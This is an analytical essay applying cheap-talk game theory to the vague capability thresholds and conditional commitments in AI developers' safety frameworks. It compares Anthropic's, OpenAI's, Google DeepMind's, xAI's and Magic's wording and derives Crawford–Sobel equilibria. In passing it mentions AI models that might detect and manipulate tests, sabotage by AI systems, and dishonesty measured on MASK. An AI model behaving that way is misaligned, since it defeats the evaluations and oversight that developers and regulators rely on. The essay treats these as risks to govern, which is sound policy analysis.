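# Vague Capability Thresholds in AI Safety Frameworks as Cheap Talk

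## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and cheap talk

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models explains how it will test them for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

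Much of the wording in safety frameworks is imprecise. The developers know far more about their models than their readers do, and they have a commercial stake in how those readers respond. Economists study this kind of communication as cheap talk, and a well-known result is that a speaker in this position can often be believed only when speaking in broad terms. Does that theory explain the wording of safety frameworks, and if so, can outsiders still learn anything from what the developers write?

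### If the model can do X, the developer will do Y

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them.

In the primer's main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such coaching. It also requires the developer to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's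 training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither release the model nor keep it.

The X in such a promise is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also discusses thresholds in computing power, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and thresholds in risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example of a risk threshold from aviation, where the US standard limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per hour of flight. Nobody can estimate the risks of an AI model nearly that reliably, so they advise companies to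 use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks.

A capability threshold is therefore a stand-in for risk, and someone has to judge when a model has reached it. The ideal test for the weapons example would compare how well two groups of novices could build and release a weapon, one with the model and one without. That experiment is too dangerous to run. Developers can instead use laboratory tasks with harmless materials or, most often, sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the threshold. Passing them is much less conclusive, and the developer has to decide whether the model is too close to the threshold.

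The developer also makes most of the other decisions. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess its models and draft a risk report. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. The board must also approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The officer also interprets the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026.

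Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic has committed to a full external review if a model has, in the company's view, crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report also omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also ask for a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes outside assessment of compliance across the industry as limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for revising the policy, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

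### "I work hard"

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. A job applicant who tells an interviewer "I work hard" is making a statement of this kind. Economists call the applicant the sender, the informed party who speaks, and the employer the receiver, who listens and then acts. A developer that publishes a safety framework is also a sender, and its receivers are regulators who may write rules, customers who may buy, and a public that may worry.

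Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that whether the employer should ignore the applicant depends on what the applicant wants. Their applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer thinks the two equally likely and has two jobs to offer, one demanding and one easy. Suppose first that Sally would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high, and miserable in the demanding one if it is low. Then she has no reason to lie, and the employer can learn her ability by asking her.

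Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim to be able whether or not she is, so the claim carries no information. In Farrell and Rabin's example, the employer gains 1 from putting an able worker in the demanding job, 3 from putting a less able one in the easy job, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally is equally likely to be able or less able, the employer gains 1.5 on average from giving her the easy job and 0.5 from giving her the demanding one, so she gets the easy job no matter what she says. If she is able, both she and the employer would have been better off with her in the demanding job. "I work hard" is usually a claim of this kind, because a lazy applicant has as much reason to make it as a diligent one.

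Economists call an outcome "babbling" when messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Wolitzky (2024) stresses in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that babbling is always possible, even when the two parties want the same thing. If the receiver ignores every word, the sender may as well say anything, and if the sender says just anything, the receiver is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when the parties share a language and the speaker has no motive to lie. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Still, the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* complained that people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained and noticed only which companies had one. A developer with an audience like that has little reason to choose its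 words carefully, whatever it intends.

Between full agreement and full conflict lies the case that matters most here. Let Sally's ability be a point on a scale, and let the employer pay more and demand more the abler it thinks she is. Sally would like to seem somewhat better than she is, but she does not want to talk herself into a job she cannot do. If her true ability is t, she would most like the employer to believe t + b. The quantity b is her bias. More generally, bias is the gap between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver would choose if fully informed. Wolitzky gives the standard formal version, in which θ is the truth and a is the receiver's action:

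receiver's payoff = −(θ − a)²
sender's payoff = −(θ + b − a)²

The receiver does best when a equals θ, and the sender does best when a equals θ + b. If θ is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the receiver would choose 0.5 and the sender would prefer 0.6. The sender can reveal everything when b is zero but can only babble when b is large. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982 that between these extremes the sender can convey some information, but only imprecisely. *Cheap Talk* (2018), an entry in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, states that the information gets noisier as the expert becomes more biased.

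An AI developer is plausibly in this middle region. It collects the revenue from a release but bears only part of any harm, so for a given level of danger it will tend to prefer lighter safeguards than a fully informed public would choose. This bias is downward, which does not change the theory. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related temptation, that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates of risk. But a developer also wants to avoid a catastrophe with its own product, which limits how far it would want to mislead anyone.

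### Signals that cost something and evidence that can be checked

An applicant could show that she is diligent more convincingly by offering to work a month unpaid than by saying so. A lazy person would find the month miserable and might not think the job worth it, so the offer separates the diligent from the rest. This is a costly signal in the sense that goes back to the economist Michael Spence. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used the term more broadly in a 2023 brief on AI, for statements or actions whose sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. This definition includes public commitments that "tie the hands" of whoever makes them.

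The two senses differ in when the sender bears the cost. The applicant bears the cost of the unpaid month whether or not she turns out to be diligent, but a public promise costs her nothing unless she breaks it. We therefore can't tell from the text of a safety framework whether it is cheap talk. The framework is a costly signal in CSET's sense if customers, employees or courts punish a breach, as some recent laws may allow, and cheap talk if nobody does.

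*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how anyone could tell apart two developers that assert the same ethical commitments when one is reporting its intentions and the other is saying what customers and regulators like to hear. Cost is one possible clue and difficulty of faking is another, though the two overlap. For example, a gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator spends energy, but the leap also depends on the speed and agility the gazelle already needs for escape, so a weak animal could not leap as high.

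In cheap talk, as Wolitzky explains, the sender can choose any message whatever the truth is, whereas with verifiable information the truth limits what the sender can send. An applicant who never worked late can say that she did, but she cannot produce genuine time sheets to show it. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a time sheet is a test result from an independent evaluator with full access to the model. A sentence in the company's own report that the model lacks some ability is closer to the applicant's unsupported claim. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that, judged before the sender learns the facts, every outcome with verifiable evidence may be better for the sender than every cheap-talk outcome, or every one may be worse.

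### Capability, cost and resolve

A developer knows more than outsiders do about how capable its model is, although its tests leave it partly uncertain too. It has a better idea of how much engineering time a safeguard would take, how long it would delay releases, and how often it would make the model refuse customers' harmless requests. It also knows, or can at least guess, its resolve, meaning how much of this burden it would bear before giving the safeguard up.

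Resolve is the hardest of these to observe, because it concerns what a company would do under pressure it may not yet have faced. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rival states about its use of powerful AI, distinguishes two ways of making a promise believable. You can convince others that you would not want to break it, or you can arrange matters so that you have no incentive to break it or cannot. A safety framework that its author can revise depends mostly on the first. Anthropic acknowledges the pressure in its own policy, writing that safety work sometimes requires sacrifices and can run against "immediate competitive and commercial priorities."

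A capability threshold defines a level of capability without describing any particular model. A developer makes a claim about capability when it later announces that a new model has not reached the threshold. A promise of safeguards mainly concerns the developer's resolve. Let c be the burden a safeguard imposes, such as delay, and r the largest burden the developer would accept to keep it. The developer keeps the promise when r is at least as large as c, and outsiders see neither number. Suppose two companies publish the same promise to pause until their safeguards are ready, but one would tolerate a delay of two months and the other a delay of a year. If the safeguards take six weeks, both companies keep the promise and outsiders can't tell which has more resolve. If the safeguards take six months, only the second company keeps it. When a company abandons a safeguard, outsiders may not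 be able to tell whether its resolve was weak or the burden was far greater than anyone had expected.

Farrell and Rabin treat talk about intentions separately from talk about facts for a related reason. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and she tells him which restaurant she is going to. If he believes her, she has a reason to go there. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. A promise to pause has little or none of this property. If regulators believe it and relax, the developer would still lose as much by pausing as before.

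A developer's conduct can provide information that the text of its safety framework does not. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The announcements were about the models' capability, but applying the safeguards was evidence of the developers' resolve, at least under the burden the safeguards imposed at the time.

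### Empty promises or honest ones

*ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, an early post named for the group that later became METR, argued that adopting such a policy should be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer will notice when further scaling is too dangerous and will react appropriately. Many readers of the frameworks feel that imprecise wording defeats this purpose. If the developer decides what counts as a "significant" ability or an "adequate" safeguard, hardly any conduct would clearly break the promise, and a company with no resolve to keep it could sign it as readily as a determined one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a review of the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks, called them underspecified and held that unilateral commitments by private companies cannot replace public policy, though it judged them better than nothing.

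The opposite intuition is that developers' promises are as precise as they can honestly make them. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. On this view, a developer that published exact figures would be guessing, and would later have to choose between following a bad rule and breaking its promise.

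Unlike either intuition, cheap-talk theory suggests that the developer may know more than it writes and still convey real information with an imprecise statement, because readers would have had no good reason to believe a more exact one.

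## Where the published frameworks are imprecise

Safety frameworks contain wording that is coarse, vague, ambiguous or discretionary, and weather forecasts can illustrate each kind. "Rain this week" is coarse because it covers seven days. "Heavy rain" is vague because it has no clear lower limit. "Rain next Friday," said on a Wednesday, is ambiguous because it could mean in two days or in nine. "We may issue a warning" is discretionary because it doesn't commit the forecaster to issuing one. The differences matter because a theory that explains one kind may not explain the others.

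### Four kinds of imprecise wording

A statement is coarse when one message covers a wide range of cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent." OpenAI removed its earlier "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its work, which leaves three possible ratings in each area: below High, High and Critical. In November 2026 OpenAI rated two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity, in a passage that the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Readers can't tell from the rating alone which model is better at hacking, or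 how far past the threshold either one is.

A coarse category can still have a precise boundary. If OpenAI defined High as a score of at least 70 percent on a named test, the label would cover very different models, but nobody could disagree about where the category began.

Vague words have no exact cutoff. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Suppose that 10 percent of novices succeed at a harmless laboratory exercise without the model. If 11 percent succeed with it, the help is not significant, and if 80 percent do, it clearly is, but 20 percent could be judged either way. Repeating the experiment would give the developer a more accurate percentage, but would not settle whether the help is "significant." The "strong argument" that Anthropic thinks a developer should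 make for the safety of such a model is vague in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty, writing that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's."

An ambiguous statement has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be precise. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress through automated research, which could mean faster than before or faster than progress would have been without AI tools. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half of last year's pace without AI tools, and that the tools kept it at that pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a case like this does not cross the threshold, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

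Anthropic's weapons threshold is similarly imprecise because the policy does not specify a baseline for measuring a model's help. A model might help novices a great deal compared with a library, but very little compared with the models other companies already sell. OpenAI's corresponding threshold measures a model's help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

Some clauses leave the developer free to act or not. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even where none of its specific commitments applies. The company could consider a pause, decide against it and still have kept its word. Outsiders could not see how seriously it had considered pausing.

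"Expect to" is a little more informative, because it is a forecast and can turn out wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. In September 2026, while it was still working on the new rules, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model had reached Critical. Outsiders can say the forecast was wrong, but they would find it hard to show that OpenAI broke a promise.

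### Thresholds and responses side by side

Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is version 2, from April 2025, and the company has been slow to replace it. In May 2026, a separate document on legal compliance (OpenAI, 2026) described the framework as still "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on November 17, is still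 organized around High and Critical.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The wording in the table comes from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 2025.

| Developer and subject | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The company will "maintain or improve on" its present protections. It expects, without a guarantee, to meet a standard it recommends to the whole industry: a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm |
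| Anthropic: sabotage by AI systems | People rely heavily on the systems, which have "extensive access" to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, so that consequential sabotage is "plausible" | The company will report on capabilities, monitoring and risk. It expects, without a guarantee, to meet the recommended standard: a "strong argument" that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
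| Anthropic: automated AI research | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation | The company will complete ambitious security projects, log and analyze its critical development work, and publish reports with outside review. It will "broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risk |
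| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Security controls that meet a "High standard," and safeguards against misuse that meet one before external deployment |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | "Halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
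| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | The model's effect is like giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant," compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet a "High standard" |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | "Halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
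| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale | General release only after a company governance body finds the argument for safety adequate, and a recommended level of security |
| Google DeepMind: automated AI research | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | A higher recommended level of security, and a governance body's review of the argument for safety |

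Anthropic is more exact about the trigger for automated research than about what it would do in response. Its policy explains that doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares the new pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The trigger is still somewhat vague, because it need only be "plausible" that automation was substantially responsible for the faster pace.

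The response to this threshold is much looser. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the "strong argument" for safety is among the recommendations. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It expects to meet the recommended standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but only to lead the industry on automated research, where it recommends the most demanding safeguards. Its plans include concrete work, such as an "eyes on everything" system of logs that AI would search for security threats and suspicious behavior. But the company describes the safety goals in its published roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments."

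Anthropic gives a reason for each of these qualifications. It says it cannot guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting, or against models that may learn to detect and manipulate tests. It also argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. These may be good reasons, but they don't help a reader predict what Anthropic will do when a model crosses the threshold. Earlier versions of its framework listed required controls for each level of capability, which the company came to regard as too rigid.

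Anthropic also deliberately leaves "catastrophic" without a number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition is fairly precise, but OpenAI's framework has no figure for how likely such harm must be before the company would refuse to release a model.

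To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw dangerous help out of the model. OpenAI describes the final decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence," so reaching a preset score does not settle the matter. The company may also act before it has decided. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls on the Astra model while the company could not yet rule out that the model was Critical.

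Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the decision depends almost entirely on how that phrase is interpreted. Its staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure the safeguards' effectiveness and how effective each must be. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the result is good enough, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, but OpenAI warns that they are not a definitive checklist.

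This procedure makes it harder for OpenAI to overlook a risk, but outsiders still don't know how much risk the company would accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, praised version 2 for its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment." For example, when OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. It judged that Astra's safeguards, which also included monitoring and limits on access, together sufficiently minimized the risk. Readers could not have worked out beforehand from the framework whether a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, or even 80 percent, would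 be enough.

The response to Critical is worded much more firmly, as an order to "halt further development", but it applies only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. Taken literally, this wording would let the company resume work as soon as it had written the standard down. Elsewhere in the framework, however, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during the development of a Critical model, which suggests that the safeguards must also be in place. It is also unclear whether "further development" means work on that one model or on every model at least as capable.

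Google DeepMind's thresholds contain fewer everyday words such as "significantly," but they rely on terms that need just as much interpretation. Someone has to choose the reference scenarios, estimate the expected harm in each, and decide when its scale is severe. The response depends on whether an internal governance body finds the safety argument adequate. The security levels come from a scale by the research organization RAND, which describes the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. Using this scale makes the levels easier to compare with other companies' standards, though Google DeepMind presents them as recommendations. The company also "aims" to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, wording that leaves notification to its discretion.

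### What happens if a rival has weaker safeguards

A developer may also change its requirements because of what another company does. Under OpenAI's framework, if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in the same area. OpenAI would have to judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

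OpenAI's argument for this is that its own safeguards can prevent less of the harm if a dangerous system is already available elsewhere. But the clause permits the most when the rival is most careless. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards at OpenAI would be more protective. OpenAI could also argue more easily that relaxing its own adds little to the overall risk, because malicious users can already go to the rival.

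"Could" leaves OpenAI free to keep its requirements or lower them, so outsiders can't predict from the clause which it will do. The duty to acknowledge the change publicly is much more precise than the rest of the clause, and if OpenAI observed it, outsiders would at least learn that the clause was in use. However, the Safety Advisory Group can also take rivals into account when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Its considerations include the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on those models, and OpenAI attaches no separate duty of public acknowledgment to that step.

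Anthropic uses firmer verbs in its commitments about competitors. It "will delay" development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead." If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its work until it can. If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

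OpenAI gives itself a permission while Anthropic accepts an obligation, but Anthropic decides whether the conditions for that obligation are met. It expects that it will often lack the information to know this and will have to use its "best judgment." A competitor's progress is usually secret, so a company that wanted to avoid delay could easily conclude that its evidence wasn't clear. An honest company could conclude the same, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two companies apart.

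Google DeepMind also wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This is less specific than the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses because it does not describe what a rival would have to do or how Google DeepMind would change its own practice.

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

A close reading of three frameworks doesn't show whether the others are any better. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve that companies had published by December 2025. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper combined each framework's grades on these criteria into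 a weighted percentage.

The scores ranged from 8 percent to about 35 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, which means much of the shortfall came from companies omitting practices that a competitor had already written down.

Two of the most common gaps are that companies generally did not set a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or specify which capabilities would make them pause development. METR's survey found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. The two findings are compatible because a framework can include a condition for halting but describe it too loosely for outsiders to know when it applies. If a framework has neither a risk limit nor a clear point for pausing, a reader who knew every test result would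 still have to guess whether the company would go ahead.

The percentages don't measure imprecision, though. A framework can lose marks for leaving out a whole subject, such as the search for unidentified risks, even if every sentence in it is clear. The criteria, weights and grades are matters of judgment, and a different team could reach different totals. Comparison with older industries is also a demanding test, because AI developers can't yet estimate risk nearly as reliably as the aviation industry can. A missing number may therefore reflect the state of the science as much as reluctance to commit.

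The assessment also covers only the documents, and a company may be more or less cautious in practice than its framework. Some of the documents have changed since the assessment. Anthropic, for example, comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its score applies to a version no longer in force.

### Exact numbers at xAI and Magic

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did set two numerical thresholds in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. To deploy a model, the company requires that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether a model will state things it does not believe when pressured to do so.

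These thresholds are precise enough that anyone given the test and the result could say whether a model had passed. But they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, not how dangerous it would be if someone got around them. A rate of 1 in 20 also doesn't show which questions the model answered. Five answers in a hundred might be harmless generalities, or they might include the one step that a weapon maker was missing. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. On the honesty test, a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass, but passing wouldn't establish whether it was safe to deploy.

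Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, set the threshold in its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024 at 50 percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. If a model exceeded that score, the policy required the company to add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, with plans for safeguards, before substantial further development or public release.

A score on programming problems is at best a rough guide to whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and Magic used it mainly to signal that more specific tests were needed. The 50 percent threshold is also inexact, because the makers of LiveCodeBench keep adding new problems and the same model can score above 50 percent on one selection and below it on another. Outsiders learned when Magic would have to write its detailed safety rules, but not what the rules would require.

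OpenAI has itself run into the limits of test scores. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, since the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts examine how the model performed against a hardened browser and operating system. It concluded that Astra was Critical only after these further checks. If the framework had defined Critical as a perfect score on the first test, outsiders could easily have checked whether Astra met the threshold, but its score might have reflected memory more than skill.

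OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, contains more numbers. The harms it covers include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI sorts models into three risk tiers, and the upper two reuse much of the wording of High and Critical. It describes the tiers for biology and chemistry as a system that "quantifies" what models can do, but they consist of phrases such as "minimal advantage" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance." OpenAI will deploy a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels" after "appropriate safety margins," but it gives no number for either.

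## Why a biased sender can communicate only in coarse categories

If a developer replaced the loose words in its framework with figures, readers would still have to decide whether to believe them. Suppose a company rates its new model 0.8 on a safety scale from 0 to 1, using tests that nobody outside has seen. If regulators believe the rating and scrutinize the company less, it has a reason to write 0.9 next time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a sender in this position can credibly report only which of a limited number of ranges the truth lies in.

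In the most widely used version of their game, the truth t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Here, t is how safe a new AI model is. The receiver is a regulator, who hears only the developer's message and chooses a, how freely the developer may sell the model. The regulator wants a to equal t. The developer wants it to equal t + b, where b is positive because the developer wants more freedom to sell than the regulator would choose to give. Both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between a and the value it wants, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

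### Why exact reports unravel

Suppose b is 0.1 and the regulator believes every report. A developer whose model has a true safety of 0.5 will report 0.6 and get exactly the freedom it wants. A regulator who understands this will subtract 0.1 from every report. But then the developer does better to report 0.7, and the regulator should subtract 0.2. Whatever discount the regulator applies, the developer wants to exaggerate by 0.1 more.

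The process never reaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Exact reporting is an equilibrium only if b is zero.

A smaller example from Wolitzky shows what would keep the developer honest. Suppose there are only four possible truths, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the bias is 3/16. A developer at 0 wants an action of 3/16. If it tells the truth, the action is 0, which misses its ideal by 3/16. If it claims 1/4, the action misses by only 1/16, so it lies. With a bias of 1/10, the developer would be honest, because even the smallest possible exaggeration would miss its ideal by 0.15, while the truth would miss by only 0.1.

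On a continuous scale, the developer can always exaggerate its model's safety slightly, but coarse categories remove that option. If the regulator distinguishes only between a "lower range" and an "upper range" of safety, a developer whose model is near the bottom has to choose between the truth and a claim that would bring it far more freedom than it wants for such a dangerous model.

An argument in Wolitzky's lecture shows that the regulator's possible responses must be at least 2b apart. For any two responses, there is a true safety level t at which the developer would be indifferent between them. The developer's ideal response there, t + b, is halfway between the two. Developers who bring about the lower response all have models no safer than t, and the regulator's response equals the average safety of those models, so it is at most t. The lower response is therefore at least b below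 the halfway point, and the higher one is the same distance above it. Because the responses must be this far apart, only a limited number fit on the scale, however many messages the developer could send.

### Where the boundaries fall

When the regulator learns only that t lies in a range, it does best to choose the midpoint, because all values in the range are equally likely and their average minimizes the squared error.

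Suppose the lower of two neighboring ranges has length L and the upper has length M. The regulator's response to the lower message is L/2 below the boundary between them, and its response to the upper message is M/2 above it. A developer exactly at the boundary wants an action b above it, so the lower response misses this developer's ideal by L/2 + b and the upper response misses it by M/2 − b.

These two misses must be equal. If the upper response were closer, developers slightly below the boundary would also prefer to claim the upper range, and the boundary would not hold. If the lower response were closer, developers slightly above the boundary would send the lower message. So:

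L/2 + b = M/2 − b
M = L + 4b

Each range is 4b longer than the one below it. A developer exactly at a boundary is indifferent between the two adjacent messages. Developers above the boundary prefer the upper message and those below it prefer the lower one, so none of them gains by misreporting its range.

If there are N ranges, their lengths must add up to 1. The first length appears N times in that sum, and the extra steps of 4b add 2bN(N − 1) in total. This gives:

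length of first range = 1/N − 2b(N − 1)
boundary number i = i/N + 2bi(i − N)

The term i/N would divide the scale into equal parts. The other term is negative for every boundary inside the scale, so the bias pushes all of them down. The first range must also have a positive length, which limits the number of ranges:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

Two ranges are possible only if b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24.

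Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium consists of ranges like these for a much broader class of preferences and probabilities, although the ranges need not grow by equal steps. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

### From three categories to none

With a bias of 0.05, three ranges are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is less than 1. Four are not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2. The three ranges have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the boundaries between them are at 0.133 and 0.467. The regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A developer at the first boundary, 0.133, wants an action of 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both of the lower responses.

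With a bias of 0.1, only two ranges are possible, with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. The regulator responds with 0.15 or 0.65. The two sides can't agree to split the scale at 0.5, even though that would tell the regulator more. If they tried, the regulator would respond with 0.25 or 0.75. A developer at 0.45 wants a response of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would claim the upper half, as would every other developer above 0.4. Once the regulator allowed for this, its responses would fall to 0.2 and 0.7, and developers above 0.35 would then claim the upper range. The boundary would keep falling, to 0.325 and then 0.3125, and settle at 0.3.

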